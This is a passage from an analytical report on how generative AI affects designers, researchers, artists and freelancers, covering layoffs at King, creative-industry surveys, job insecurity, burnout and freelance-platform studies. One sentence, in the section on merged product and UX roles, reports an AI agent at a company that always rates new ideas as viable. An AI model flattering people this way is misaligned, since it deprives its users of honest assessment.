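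Video Games Chronicle mentions UX designers among those affected, but the original report refers to UX writers. Level designers arrange a game's puzzles, which is a different job from designing its menus and buttons. The case is therefore better evidence about writers and game designers than about UX designers.

In the same report, an employee who attended meetings on the day of the layoffs gave a second explanation for the cuts. The employee said that King's leaders wanted to remove layers of management and had called staff too specialised, so that "we need to merge and generalize". If this account of management's reasons is accurate, King was merging jobs rather than replacing staff with AI, and one person would still do some of the work of both jobs. AI might also have made such mergers possible, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

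King's earlier argument and its employees' complaint can also both be true. If a designer needed one hour to check and update each level, all 18,700 levels would take one person about ten years of working time. If AI's first pass cut the hour to 15 minutes, the job would take about two and a half years. King could choose to use the time saved to make better levels or to reduce the team. To show that AI had displaced designers, one would need to know who made the levels after the cuts and how many designers King still employed to make them.

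### What creative employers are cutting

The three companies may be unusual. The *AI & Creativity Report* from D&AD (2026), a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, gives a broader view based on interviews with 197 creative leaders. It mainly warns that entry-level jobs are disappearing while AI takes over the repetitive tasks that remain. D&AD says the repetition "was the curriculum" (quoted in Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*), because juniors used to learn to judge work by producing layouts, mock-ups and first drafts.

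Young people's share of agency jobs has fallen. Staff aged 25 and under now make up 11.8% of the workforce at UK member agencies of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, down from 17.4% three years earlier. In the United States, people aged 20 to 24 held 10.5% of advertising and public relations jobs in 2019 and 6.5% in 2024. Part of the American decline could predate generative AI, and both countries' figures include many people who aren't designers. D&AD also blames mergers and cost-cutting by the big advertising groups. Only 8% of UK agencies directly attribute headcount reductions to AI, although an agency that doesn't replace a departing junior may not attribute that to AI.

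D&AD also found that 70% of agencies hadn't changed what they charge even though AI had made their work faster, and it concludes that clients have received the benefit. That follows only if agencies bill by the hour. If a campaign that used to take 100 hours at £100 an hour now takes 70, the client pays £7,000 instead of £10,000, and the agency has less money for salaries. With a fixed fee of £10,000, the agency keeps the saving and could afford to train a junior.

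The organisation's awards offer a rough test of whether AI output still needs human judgement. Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* reports that 56.2% of the 2026 entries that declared some use of AI used generative AI, compared with 44.7% of the winners that declared AI. This implies that, among entries declaring AI, those with generative AI won about 37% less often than those without it. The entries without generative AI may have been better, or the judges may have marked down anything they knew was generated. Generative AI may also be more common in categories where winning is harder.

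D&AD wants employers to redesign junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. Shutterstock Studios, which sponsored D&AD's report, has a commercial interest in creative production, but the cheapest option for an agency would be to hire no juniors at all. Like Olga Pirog's ideas for training writers at IG, the proposal depends on people being able to learn to judge work without producing much of it.

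### Whether merged roles keep design judgement

Marty Cagan, who founded the training firm Silicon Valley Product Group, thinks the answer depends on what a company asks its teams to do. *AI and the Future of the Product Role* (Cagan, 2026) distinguishes two ways of working. In the "project model", executives give a team a list of features and judge success by whether the team ships them. In the "product model", they give the team a problem to solve and a result to achieve.

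Cagan argues that AI is making two kinds of product job less relevant: the manager who coordinates the delivery of prescribed features, and the "product owner" who manages the engineers' queue of work. Both exist to keep delivery moving, which AI agents increasingly do. A third kind of product manager works out what is worth building by testing prototypes with users, colleagues and engineers. Cagan expects this job to become more important, because once building is quick, deciding what to build is the main source of delay.

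If the online shop's executives ask for a one-page checkout by March, a builder can meet that target in an afternoon, with the account step included. If they instead ask for a tenth fewer abandoned baskets, the builder has to find out why shoppers leave. That assignment requires design judgement, whether one person or three do the work.

Even so, Cagan doubts that companies can manage with builders alone. In Modern CTO's interview *Marty Cagan on Product Management Theater in the Age of AI*, he said that engineers contribute knowledge of what is possible, designers cover the user experience, and product managers must know the customers and the business. Cagan (2026), in *Experts Lead Experts*, adds that people who lead designers must be expert designers themselves. This is a problem for a merged career ladder, where a builder's manager may come from product management. Such a manager might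 credit the builder for launching a checkout without mentioning that it lacks a screen for declined cards.

Cagan bases his argument on his experience with technology companies, not on a comparison of merged and separate teams, and his firm sells training in the product model. Separate roles also don't guarantee that people exercise judgement. In the project model that Cagan criticises, designers already draw features that somebody else has chosen, so merging their jobs would remove less judgement than their titles suggest.

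Merging product and UX jobs seems riskier in large organisations. Gothelf (2026), in *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company*, describes two relatives whose employers are combining them, one with ten people in those jobs and the other with 350. Gothelf, who writes and teaches about product design, argues that slow reviews and tests used to stop many bad ideas simply because shipping was expensive. Ten colleagues can still discuss what each of them is building, which isn't possible among 350.

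At one of these companies, an AI agent assesses new ideas using competitors' products, internal data and simulated customers, then draws the screens. Gothelf says it always rates the idea as viable. LinkedIn's critical agents are supposed to find problems with ideas, and a company could check whether its own agents do this by counting the proposals people drop because of them.

Gothelf's main remedy is to separate the right to build from the right to ship. Anyone may make a prototype, but a new feature reaches more customers only as the evidence for it improves. This would preserve design judgement in a merged team if someone with design expertise could stop a launch, but it would do little if the only checks were on security and speed.

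The staff accounts from King suggest a different danger. User researchers find out how players respond to what level designers make. If King did cut many of its researchers, the remaining generalists would have less evidence for their judgements, however good their tools or taste.

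## How secure designers, researchers and product managers feel

King's staff thought that many user researchers and level designers were at risk. Researchers and designers also felt significantly less secure in their jobs than product managers did in *AI in UX*, a survey of 521 UX practitioners by Maria Rosala and Rachel Banawa. Nielsen Norman Group, which sells UX training and consulting, published the results in October 2026.

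"Significantly" presumably has its statistical meaning here: chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though the difference could still be small. The result also only compares the groups, so designers might feel fairly safe and product managers very safe, or both might be frightened.

### Who answered and how they felt about AI

The firm ran the survey from 24 August to 11 September 2026 and recruited respondents through its own channels, according to Pipeline Mag's *The Time AI Saves Designers Doesn't Stay With Them* (2026), an AI-written article about the results. The questions covered the AI tools respondents used, barriers to using them, how AI affected the time tasks took, feelings about AI at work, job security and the future of their role, and respondents could also leave a comment.

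Over 99% of respondents had access to generative AI at work, and 47% used a coding agent or app builder. Respondents rated AI's effect on task time at an average of 4.2 out of 5, where 3 meant no change, so most found that AI sped up their work. Their feelings about AI at work were only mildly positive, averaging 3.57 out of 5.

The comments were gloomier than the average rating. Of the 226 people who left one, 69% expressed some negative sentiment, which is about 156 people, or 30% of everyone surveyed. If everyone who left no comment had complaints too, the share would be 87%, so the comments alone are weak evidence of how common complaints were. Nielsen Norman Group urges caution because people with strong views were more likely to comment. Another reason for caution is that two AI models coded the sentiment. A comment that praised AI's speed but complained about its errors would presumably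 count as partly negative, which helps explain how the comments and the average rating can both be accurate.

### Mandates, expectations and other people's prototypes

One respondent described "the constant push from management to use it more and more". Nielsen Norman Group links tracking AI use to people using it for show, and a product manager at Microsoft similarly described a "visibility game". Employers restricted 59% of respondents to an approved set of tools, and only 12% could use whatever they liked. The benefits were clearest for people who controlled how they used AI. Control also matters for job security, since Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt's definition of job insecurity includes a feeling of powerlessness.

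Many commenters lost the time they saved, either because employers expected more output or because they had to repair what colleagues had generated. One person reported trying to fix "completely unusable prototypes made by a product manager". Another complained of "double work" caused by "the slop of others". Pipeline Mag notes that Nielsen Norman Group gives no job titles for these two, so they may not have been designers. Some commenters were happy, including one who could now finish most days' work "within hours".

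Repairing a product manager's prototype might reassure a designer that the team still needs him, or make him fear for the parts of the job he values (qualitative insecurity). The comments don't show which reaction is more common.

### An important role and an insecure job

Despite these complaints, 65% of respondents expected their role to remain important or grow. Designers and researchers can expect this and still feel less secure, because a role can stay important while some of the people in it lose their jobs. Suppose the online shop has four designers and AI lets three of them do all the work. All four can believe that design will matter to the shop as much as before, while each faces a one in four chance of losing the job. The shop might also keep all four positions but want people who can ship code, which would put a designer who can't code at risk.

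Many people rate their profession's prospects differently from their own. *How tech workers really feel about work right now* (Segal and Rachitsky, May 2025) reports survey answers from more than 8,200 readers of Lenny's Newsletter, a publication about building products. Respondents rated their optimism about their job function in light of AI and, separately, about their own career. The two ratings matched for 45% of respondents, while 32% were more optimistic about their function and 23% were more optimistic about their career. A career is longer than a job, so this isn't quite the same as comparing a profession's prospects with the security of one's own job.

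Another possible explanation is that the optimists and the insecure are different people, since 35% of Nielsen Norman Group's respondents did not expect their role to stay important or grow. Product managers may also have raised the share who did, which was 65%. If, for example, they made up a fifth of the sample and 85% of them were optimistic, the figure for everyone else would be 60%.

### Surveys with other audiences

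The product managers in this sample are unusual because they have enough interest in UX to answer a UX publisher's survey. They may already do a lot of UX work and feel secure because they can cover two roles, while some designers might visit the publisher's website because they are worried about their careers. If so, recruiting through the website would exaggerate the gap between how secure the two groups feel. A general tendency for anxious people to answer surveys would affect the gap less, because it would lower both groups' scores.

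The best check is a survey with a different audience, which Segal and Rachitsky (2026) report in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*. In this second edition of their survey, which covered about 6,000 people, designers and researchers had more anxiety about AI and more fear of job loss than any other role, including product managers. One survey drew on a UX publisher's audience and the other on a newsletter with a large following among product managers, so the same quirk of recruitment probably doesn't explain both results.

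| Worry in the 2026 survey | Designers or researchers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious about their job security | 51% of researchers | 15% of founders |
| Losing their job to AI | 36% of researchers | 22% of all respondents |
| Having to do more for the same pay | 61% of designers | 51% of all respondents |

Founders are a poor stand-in for product managers because they have far more control over whether their jobs continue. People in data and analytics were slightly more likely than researchers to fear losing their job to AI (38%), so UX roles didn't have the most extreme results on every question.

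ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6,000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026) goes too far in describing tech workers' uncertainty as unrelated to layoffs. When asked separately about layoffs for any reason, 41% of respondents were at least moderately worried about losing their job in the next year. Many people apparently fear a layoff without expecting AI to be the cause.

Segal, who has led research teams at several technology companies, admits to not being objective about researchers and designers. In a podcast interview reproduced in StationLM's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026), Segal also stresses that the answers describe how people feel about their roles, not how well AI can do the work.

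Designers may not feel especially insecure compared with the whole workforce. The payroll company ADP surveyed 39,000 workers in 36 countries in late summer 2025, and fewer than one in four felt confident that their job was safe. The share was 30% among knowledge workers who use expertise to create something new, a group that should include most designers (Fortune, 2026). But designers could be well below the average for such a broad group, and the survey is a year older than Nielsen Norman Group's.

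### Why product managers might feel safer

Product managers may feel safer because AI lets them make things themselves. Pipeline Mag describes a randomised trial in which 50 product designers and 50 product managers each did three design tasks, some of them with Figma Make, which generates prototypes. Access to the tool cut completion times by about 20%, and product managers gained more than designers. The trial's abstract doesn't mention any measure of quality, so the extra speed may have produced more prototypes that can't be used. Even so, bargaining power shifts from designers to product managers who no longer have to wait for them.

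Designers have gained new abilities too, and many now ship code. This explanation therefore works only if the new abilities are worth more to product managers, or if employers reward product managers more for them. An AI productivity survey by Lenny's Newsletter gives it some support. Designers saw the fewest benefits of any group, with 45% reporting a positive return from AI, compared with 78% of founders. However, this again compares designers with founders, not product managers.

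Nielsen Norman Group's survey could partly test this explanation, because it covered both tools and job security. If the explanation is right, product managers who use app builders should feel more secure than those who don't. But such a difference wouldn't prove that the tools were the cause.

Another possibility is that designers' output is easier to imitate. An executive can look at a generated checkout page and think it is as good as the designer's. Nobody can generate a product manager's agreement with the finance department in the same way, or at least not as something an executive can judge by looking at a screen.

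This explanation fits researchers less well, because much of their work involves other people. Nielsen Norman Group found that practitioners used AI least for work with users. But an employer may skip user interviews and accept a cheap substitute, such as an AI summary of customer complaints. Segal and Rachitsky describe researchers who feel that their work is passing "not to other roles but to AI".

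Two results from the 2026 tech-worker survey suggest that AI's ability to do people's work is not the main cause of their job insecurity. Half of the respondents said AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent, but how much respondents said it was replacing had almost no relation to how much they worried about layoffs (a correlation of 0.05). Engineers were also less worried than Segal had expected given how good AI had become at coding. If AI's ability to do the work were enough to cause insecurity, engineers should be among the most worried.

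But the correlation combines all roles, so it could hide opposite patterns among them. An engineer may be glad to hand over routine code because the company always has more software to build, while a designer who loses routine screens may have no other work to replace them. How secure people feel could depend more on what they expect their employer to do with the saved time than on how much of their job AI can do. Nielsen Norman Group can't test the imitation explanation with its survey alone, because it didn't compare anyone's work with AI output or ask employers which substitutes they would accept.

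The gap may also have older causes. Layoffs and hiring freezes were widespread in UX in 2023 and early 2024, and could have made designers feel insecure regardless of AI. The market began to stabilise late in 2024, but entry-level jobs remained scarce, according to The Human2AI's *State of UX 2026* (2026), a summary of Nielsen Norman Group's annual review of the field. In the May 2025 survey, designers and researchers already showed the largest decline in sentiment over the previous year. Much of their pessimism therefore came before the tools of 2026, although generative AI was already widely used by May 2025.

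Merholz (2026), in *Design Fucked Around and is Finding Out*, blames choices designers made over the past decade. Merholz, a consultant on how companies organise design, told a conference in 2014 that UX designers' work included gathering insights about users, making business cases and planning what to release when. An audience member asked, "Isn't that product management?" At the time, Merholz had never seen a product manager do those things. Since then, Merholz argues, product managers have learned to talk to customers and connect their work to business value, while designers concentrated on visual interfaces, component libraries and "craft".

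If that is right, designers gave up much of what Abbott would call abstract knowledge and kept the technique, shortly before AI made it easy to obtain. But Merholz's account is one consultant's view of the profession, and it doesn't easily explain why researchers, who kept the knowledge of users that designers supposedly neglected, also feel insecure. Merholz also concedes that many product managers still just ship what they are told to.

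Nielsen Norman Group surveyed each person only once, so its results can't separate the effects of AI from these older causes. They don't show whether the gap between roles grew after AI arrived or had existed since the layoffs. To find out, researchers would need earlier answers to the same question, ideally from the same people.

The three roles may also differ in seniority. Fortune (2026) reported in March that ADP found 18% of workers who manage nobody felt their job was safe, compared with 21% of frontline managers and 35% of top executives. Modest differences in seniority would therefore explain little of the gap between the roles, unless many of the product managers were executives.

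Type of employment could matter more. In Segal and Rachitsky's 2026 survey, contractors and freelancers were the most worried about layoffs of any employment type. By company size, worry was highest at companies with more than 10,000 people. If, for example, more of the designers and researchers in Nielsen Norman Group's sample were freelancers, they would probably have felt less secure than the product managers even if AI had affected all three roles equally. The firm recorded what kind of organisation people worked for, so it could check this by comparing designers and product managers only within large companies.

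## The emotional burden on designers and artists

Designers can feel secure in their jobs and still dislike what AI is doing to their work. *User Experience Design Professionals' Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Cao et al., 2024) is an early record of such feelings, based on interviews between April and July 2023 with 20 UX designers from 15 companies in Europe and the United States. Eleven of the designers had more than five years' experience and seven had less than three.

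All 20 designers expected AI to take over repetitive work, such as writing placeholder text and adapting layouts to different screens. The experienced designers were confident that their originality and understanding of users would protect the rest of their work. One said they might start to worry once AI could accurately simulate a designer's reasoning. Interface generators in 2026 produce explanations of their designs, but these are not always accurate.

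Fears about lost skills and unemployment came mainly from senior designers, who were talking about juniors. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what seniors expected to happen to juniors than of how juniors felt.

### Lost skills and creativity exhaustion

The designers described two ways of losing skills. Experienced designers who spend the day correcting AI drafts get out of practice at starting from nothing, and one feared becoming "more of an editor". Juniors may never get that practice. One senior designer asked how companies that replaced juniors with "prompters" would train the prompters, since expertise comes from years of doing the tasks that AI would take. One senior expected AI to turn designers into generalists, while another expected them to become specialists who lose sight of the whole project.

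People interviewed about vibe coding two years later had the same fear for juniors. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) suggest a further cause in *At What Cost?*, a position paper about software teams that has no data of its own. They argue that juniors who take their questions to AI stop asking colleagues, so they miss the explanations that come with the answers. None of this research has tested designers' skills over several years, so the fear remains plausible but unproven.

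"Creativity exhaustion" is Li and colleagues' own term for the strain of keeping up with AI's output. They argue that people feel they must match AI's speed. AI also lets more people make competent images, which raises the bar for originality, so designers push themselves harder to stay ahead. The paper's abstract lists creativity exhaustion among the threats to junior designers, but in 2023 it was a prediction, which Li and colleagues made in the discussion section without quoting any designer who felt that way.

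Later research supports the claim about speed. Abrahamsen and Sjödell (2026), as cited by Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, interviewed 20 expert industrial designers, who reported pressure to work faster and a risk of leaving small decisions to the tool. A Chinese game artist went from one concept drawing a week to three a day, about 15 times the output, for almost the same salary.

The claim about juniors has less support. Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 882 creative professionals, many of them tired and anxious. Chatfield (2026) reports that 69% had experienced burnout in the past year, and that the rate was highest among mid-career people, at 77%. However, juniors who never found a job wouldn't be in such a survey, and burnout has other causes. Prolific North's *More than half of creative freelancers report rising stress as budgets tighten*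 (2026) attributes the rising stress reported by more than half of self-employed creatives to clients' budgets, rising costs and financial uncertainty.

### Artists who refuse to use AI

Illustrators and concept artists have reacted more strongly than the UX designers did. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, after checking the portfolios or other credentials of those recruited online. Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. Three quarters said it had made their job or supply of clients less secure, and 57% said they had lost bargaining power.

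The sample in Jiang and colleagues' survey leans towards opponents of AI. The first author, who is also an illustrator, used personal contacts and social media to invite people to a study of AI's effects on the workplace. Artists with no complaint had little reason to reply. Gallup reports that roughly one in four US workers in artistic occupations use AI frequently, so at most about three quarters of them never use it, compared with 85% of the survey's respondents. The survey shows how firm the opposition is in some communities of artists, but not how common it is in the profession.

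The written answers show where the pressure comes from. About a third of the artists had bosses or clients who encouraged AI use, about a third had ones who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Those who felt encouraged tended to be employees. One artist's former boss had told staff that anyone who wanted a future at the company had to "embrace Ai". Those who felt discouraged were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Freelancers may therefore have less job security than employees but more freedom to refuse to use AI.

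Artists who refuse to use AI are still affected by it. Some had to work from images their clients had generated with AI. Others feared being falsely accused of using AI, and one now records the making of most pieces as proof. An illustrator warned that art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using AI. The same person could face pressure from an advertising agency that demands AI and a publisher that forbids it.

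Game workers' opinions have moved in the same direction. In the 2026 survey by GDC, which organises a large conference for game developers, 52% thought generative AI was harming their industry, up from 18% two years earlier. The figure was 64% among visual and technical artists. The question was about the industry, so a person could agree without being distressed at work. According to Wccftech's *AI Is Theft, I Have to Use It Otherwise I'll Get Fired*, some of the critics use AI because they feel they have to.

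### Anger over training data

Many artists object to AI because developers trained image generators on their work without asking. One queer artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) said that "no one asked their permission". Another feared having no way to opt out, and wouldn't have trusted developers to honour an opt-out anyway. The artists in the study accepted some kinds of copying. They thought it was fine to draw over a template that its maker had shared for that purpose, but wrong to trace a finished drawing.

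The use of people's work without credit has become a more prominent issue since image generators appeared. *Designing Participatory AI* (Inie, Falk and Tanimoto, 2023) surveyed 23 creative professionals in late 2022, and only one directly raised it. Most of the 23 worked in software-related fields, though, where fewer people make a living from a recognisable drawing style.

Compensation alone might not resolve artists' concerns. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) examines consent, credit and compensation as separate demands. Some of the creative workers interviewed wanted their names on work that AI had derived from theirs, while others thought this would associate them with bad images.

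### Seventeen painters over five years

In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, with a questionnaire and an interview each year. At the start, eleven were professionals and six were hobbyists. The painters rated each questionnaire statement from 0 to 10.

| Average agreement (0–10) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
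|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

In 2021 the painters treated AI as a toy. A year later AI images were all over their social media, and they were angry. Then the images improved, colleagues and clients began to expect them to use AI, and most of them adopted it. One professional said in 2024, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice". Their concern about copyright kept growing even as they came to like the tools.

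By 2025 the excitement had turned to fatigue. Six painters found AI pictures monotonous or too perfect, and five reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. Yet the five professionals with complete records rated their concern about falling demand at only about 2.5 out of 10 on average, even though one of them was the game artist whose output had risen sharply without a matching raise. People may rate a tool highly because it works well while resenting how their employer uses it.

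The numbers should be treated with some caution because Meng and colleagues report that 13 painters remained in the last two years, but averages such as 8.07 and 7.57 are only possible with 14. The group is also too small to represent Chinese painters in general. The study is still useful because it shows the same people changing their minds, which one-off surveys can't do. Someone who interviewed them only in 2022 would have expected their refusal to last.

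The 2025 interviews also contain the clearest evidence of lost identity. One painter, a hobbyist with no job to lose, said, "I have no meaning anymore." Others divided up the work to keep part of it their own. One always paints the character's face by hand. Another draws the sketch, lets AI colour it and then corrects the result.

Losing an identity can easily lead to grief. These studies include accounts of loss, but none measured grief with a psychological scale. An art director who also does concept art told Jiang and colleagues, "They fired me, so it has been a very hard pill to swallow." An illustrator found it demoralising to watch younger artists give up. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) introduces a film based on a survey of more than 2,000 US arts graduates. One artist in the article recalls a client who asked her to redo an AI picture in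 her own style. Someone told another artist to "get over it" when she had doubts about AI. These accounts don't establish how common such losses are.

### Job insecurity and exhaustion

*Association Between AI Awareness and Emotional Exhaustion* found that, among employees in general, those who were more aware of AI also reported more exhaustion, and that job insecurity accounted for part of the link. *Artificial intelligence (AI) adoption and Chinese art teachers' career exploration behavior*, which looks at a group closer to designers, argues that stress arises when people see a threat to something they value, such as a stable job or the worth of a rare skill. *Assessing the Effect of Artificial Intelligence Anxiety on Turnover Intention*, a study of small and medium-sized Turkish firms, adds that anxious employees become exhausted and start thinking about leaving. One costume designer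 and illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey was thinking about leaving and planned a doctorate in another field.

The most detailed figures are for software developers. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025) surveyed 442 of them. It measured burnout with four questions, each answered on a scale of 1 to 5, about whether their workload was manageable, how exhausted they felt, whether they had lost interest, and how secure they felt about their future. It then estimated how burnout varied with each of three other factors, holding the other two constant.

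| | Standardised link with burnout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job demands (workload and pressure to use AI) | 0.398 | 0.313 to 0.483 |
| Job resources (autonomy and help with learning AI) | −0.360 | −0.445 to −0.278 |
| Favourable view of AI | −0.246 | −0.334 to −0.148 |

The first figure means that a developer whose job demands were one standard deviation above average would typically score about 0.4 standard deviations above average on burnout. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 65th percentile. The three factors together account for about 40% of the differences in burnout, a fairly large share for a survey of this kind.

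Some of the link comes from overlap between the survey questions. One workload statement, "I often have to do more work than I can do well", is close to the burnout question about a manageable workload. The burnout measure also includes feeling insecure, so the figures can't show whether insecurity leads to exhaustion. Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI heightens burnout, but the model behind these figures doesn't include how much people used it. General workload also mattered more than pressure to use AI, and a busy developer might have had too much work even without AI.

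A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether job insecurity causes exhaustion or the reverse. Suppose the shop's checkout designer feels both. Worry about AI may be keeping him awake, or he may be exhausted for other reasons, fall behind, and then fear that his manager will replace him. A budget cut could also cause both feelings. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same designers in January and June and checking whether insecurity in January predicts a rise in exhaustion by June. That would help establish which came first, although a budget cut in December could still explain both.

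Guizani and colleagues describe "oversight fatigue", the strain on developers who used to write code and now mostly review it. The UX designer feared a similar change, from designer to editor. Developers can often run a test to see whether AI's code works, but designers have no such test for whether a layout is original or a checkout page feels trustworthy. A designer who reviews AI's work may therefore find it harder to know when to stop.

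### Hidden AI use and withheld expertise

*Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells design assets and AI tools. It found that 58% used AI every day and that over half didn't tell their clients. Earlier interviews found that some people hide their AI use out of pride, and the risk of being blacklisted gives them a stronger reason to hide it. This also harms artists who don't use AI, because clients who can't tell who is hiding it become suspicious of everyone.

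Workers may also keep their expertise to themselves. Companies have started to turn employees' methods into "agent skills", reusable instructions that let an AI agent do similar work. If the online shop asked its designer to explain how he decides which fields a form needs, so that an agent could design the next one, he could reasonably wonder whether he was training his replacement.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, none of them designers. Participants handled a realistic problem from their own field, such as a customer who wanted a large discount. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. AI turned their responses into a summary of their expertise, which they could correct. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to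 decide either whether AI systems could reuse the material or whether human professionals could.

| | Reuse by AI systems | Reuse by human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to share | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | 30 of 31 (96.8%) |
| Expected to lose influence as an expert (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.10 |
| Expected to lose control over how others interpret it (1–7) | 4.70 | 3.94 |
| More willing if credited (4 = no change, 7 = much more) | 6.07 | 4.97 |
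| More willing if able to correct or withdraw it (same scale) | 6.03 | 5.26 |

The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but only seven people refused to share with AI, compared with one in the other group. If one fewer person had refused to share with AI, the p-value would have been about 0.053, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The main finding is therefore suggestive, and a larger experiment could easily find a smaller gap. The evidence for a difference over credit is much stronger.

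Five people in the AI group raised the fear of replacement in their own words, compared with one in the other group. But when the researchers asked directly, both groups wanted protection against replacement about equally. Some people in the AI group also wanted to know each time the system used their material and to have the option of withdrawing permission later. Not everyone wanted credit by name, because the material could include awkward details about colleagues.

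Most people agreed to share even with AI, and nearly everyone agreed to share with humans. One salesperson saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics". So there was no sign in the experiment that workers are reluctant to train their colleagues. But at work, it may be hard to keep training colleagues separate from training AI. If the checkout designer explains his method to a junior in a meeting that AI transcribes, he may have taught both. Also, no participant's job depended on the answer, so designers who fear a layoff might share less, or share more because they don't dare to refuse.

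### Relief and enjoyment

Many creative workers enjoy using AI, at least for some tasks. Thirteen of the 23 people in Inie and colleagues' early survey were excited about what it could add to their work, and only three were clearly worried about being replaced. The UX designers interviewed in 2023 liked having a rough draft because it meant they didn't have to fear an empty canvas. Procter & Gamble employees, who weren't designers, also felt more positive after a day of working with AI.

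Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports the highest figure, with 84.8% of US creative professionals feeling positive about AI's effect on brainstorming. Adobe sells such tools and has an interest in the result, but people may plausibly enjoy brainstorming with AI because they choose among the ideas, can discard bad ones without harm, and don't have to treat the output as finished. The figure doesn't show that the same people felt positive about AI's effect on their income or careers. In Envato's survey, only one in four creatives had gained financially from AI.

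Some people with mixed feelings about generative AI can still enjoy it. One Chinese painter felt "both scared and thrilled" by an AI picture that was better than many human ones. Of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 17% felt positive about the future of their career. Some of them trusted their ability to adapt, while others expected customers to value handmade work more. One illustrator and printmaker said AI images had "brought me more customers".

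Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026) found mid-career professionals among the most enthusiastic about AI and younger people the least excited, and suggests that confidence and stability make AI easier to accept. This fits the 2023 interviews, in which experienced designers felt sure of their abilities. It seems to conflict with the high burnout among mid-career creatives, but people may like a tool and still be worn out by their workload, and the two surveys reached different people.

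Control over which tasks go to AI probably explains some of the difference between enjoyment and strain. One of the UX designers wanted AI as an apprentice that would fill in colours and draw lines, explaining, "I very much enjoy the UI and UX Design". Designers could feel relief when they give AI the dull tasks, but a sense of loss if a manager gives the same tool the interesting ones.

### Reducing the strain

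If control matters, employers could start by letting designers decide when to use AI. In Feng and colleagues' survey, autonomy contributed more than training to the link between job resources and lower burnout. Developers at larger companies had less autonomy and more pressure to use AI, but also more help with learning it. The evidence is correlational, so exhaustion may instead make people see their jobs as less free. A company could test whether more control reduces burnout by letting randomly chosen teams opt out of its AI targets for six months.

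Training in AI tools may make students less anxious about the task but more concerned about their long-term careers, according to *The psychological mechanism and heterogeneity of art design students' intention*, a study of how art and design students decide whether to use AI. For example, a student who learns to generate a good poster in ten minutes may stop fearing the software but start worrying that clients will pay for less of a designer's time.

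Guizani and colleagues recommend time set aside for learning, clear guidance on when to rely on AI, and mentoring, and call for research into which of these work. Mentoring looks promising for designers because it also addresses the fear about juniors' skills. However, it takes senior designers' time, and an employer that has already raised targets to absorb the hours saved by AI will have none to spare.

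## Freelance designers after the arrival of image generators

Online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork are likely to show displacement before payrolls do. Clients post jobs that last a few days or weeks, and a client who generates an image instead of commissioning one doesn't post a job. An employer with less illustration to do would have to dismiss a salaried illustrator or find them other tasks, and either takes time. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* adds that platforms keep detailed public records of jobs and earnings, so researchers can follow the changes month by month.

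Platform records cover only part of most freelancers' work. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), the average Upwork freelancer started a job every two or three months and earned about $200 a month on the platform. Most of these freelancers must have had other income, so a percentage fall in their platform earnings usually means a smaller percentage fall in their total income.

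### Difference-in-differences

Demand for all freelance work rises and falls with the economy, so researchers estimate the effect of image generators by comparing the change in design job posts with the change in posts for work that image generators can't do. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose design posts fall from 100 a month to 80 over a year, while data entry posts fall from 100 to 97. Design posts would presumably have fallen by 3 anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 17 posts a month.

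This comparison assumes that the two kinds of job post would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers can't observe 2023 without image generators, so they check whether the trends matched before the release. That check wouldn't detect a slump in the games industry that began in the same month as the release and cut orders for artwork but not for data entry.

The result also measures the change in design posts only relative to data-entry posts. If design posts had stayed at 100 while data-entry posts rose to 117, the estimate would again be 17 points. Illustrators who lose work can also affect the comparison group. If they start bidding for data-entry jobs, the people who already did those jobs earn less, and a study that compares the two groups' earnings will underestimate the harm to illustrators.

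### The first year and a half

Four studies used this method on data ending in 2023. Hui and colleagues followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts on a large global platform. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, looked at both posts and bids. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 skill groups.

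| Study | Period | Image work and its comparison group | Result for image work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | January 2022 to April 2023 | Freelancers in design, image editing and art, against those in less affected occupations | 2.1% fewer jobs a month and 5.2% lower earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 to July 2023 | Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling, against posts for manual-intensive work | 17% fewer posts |
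| Liu and colleagues | September 2021 to August 2023 | Groups of jobs that require image skills, against other jobs | No significant effect |
| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 to September 2023 | Graphic design and illustration were part of the comparison group | Not estimated |
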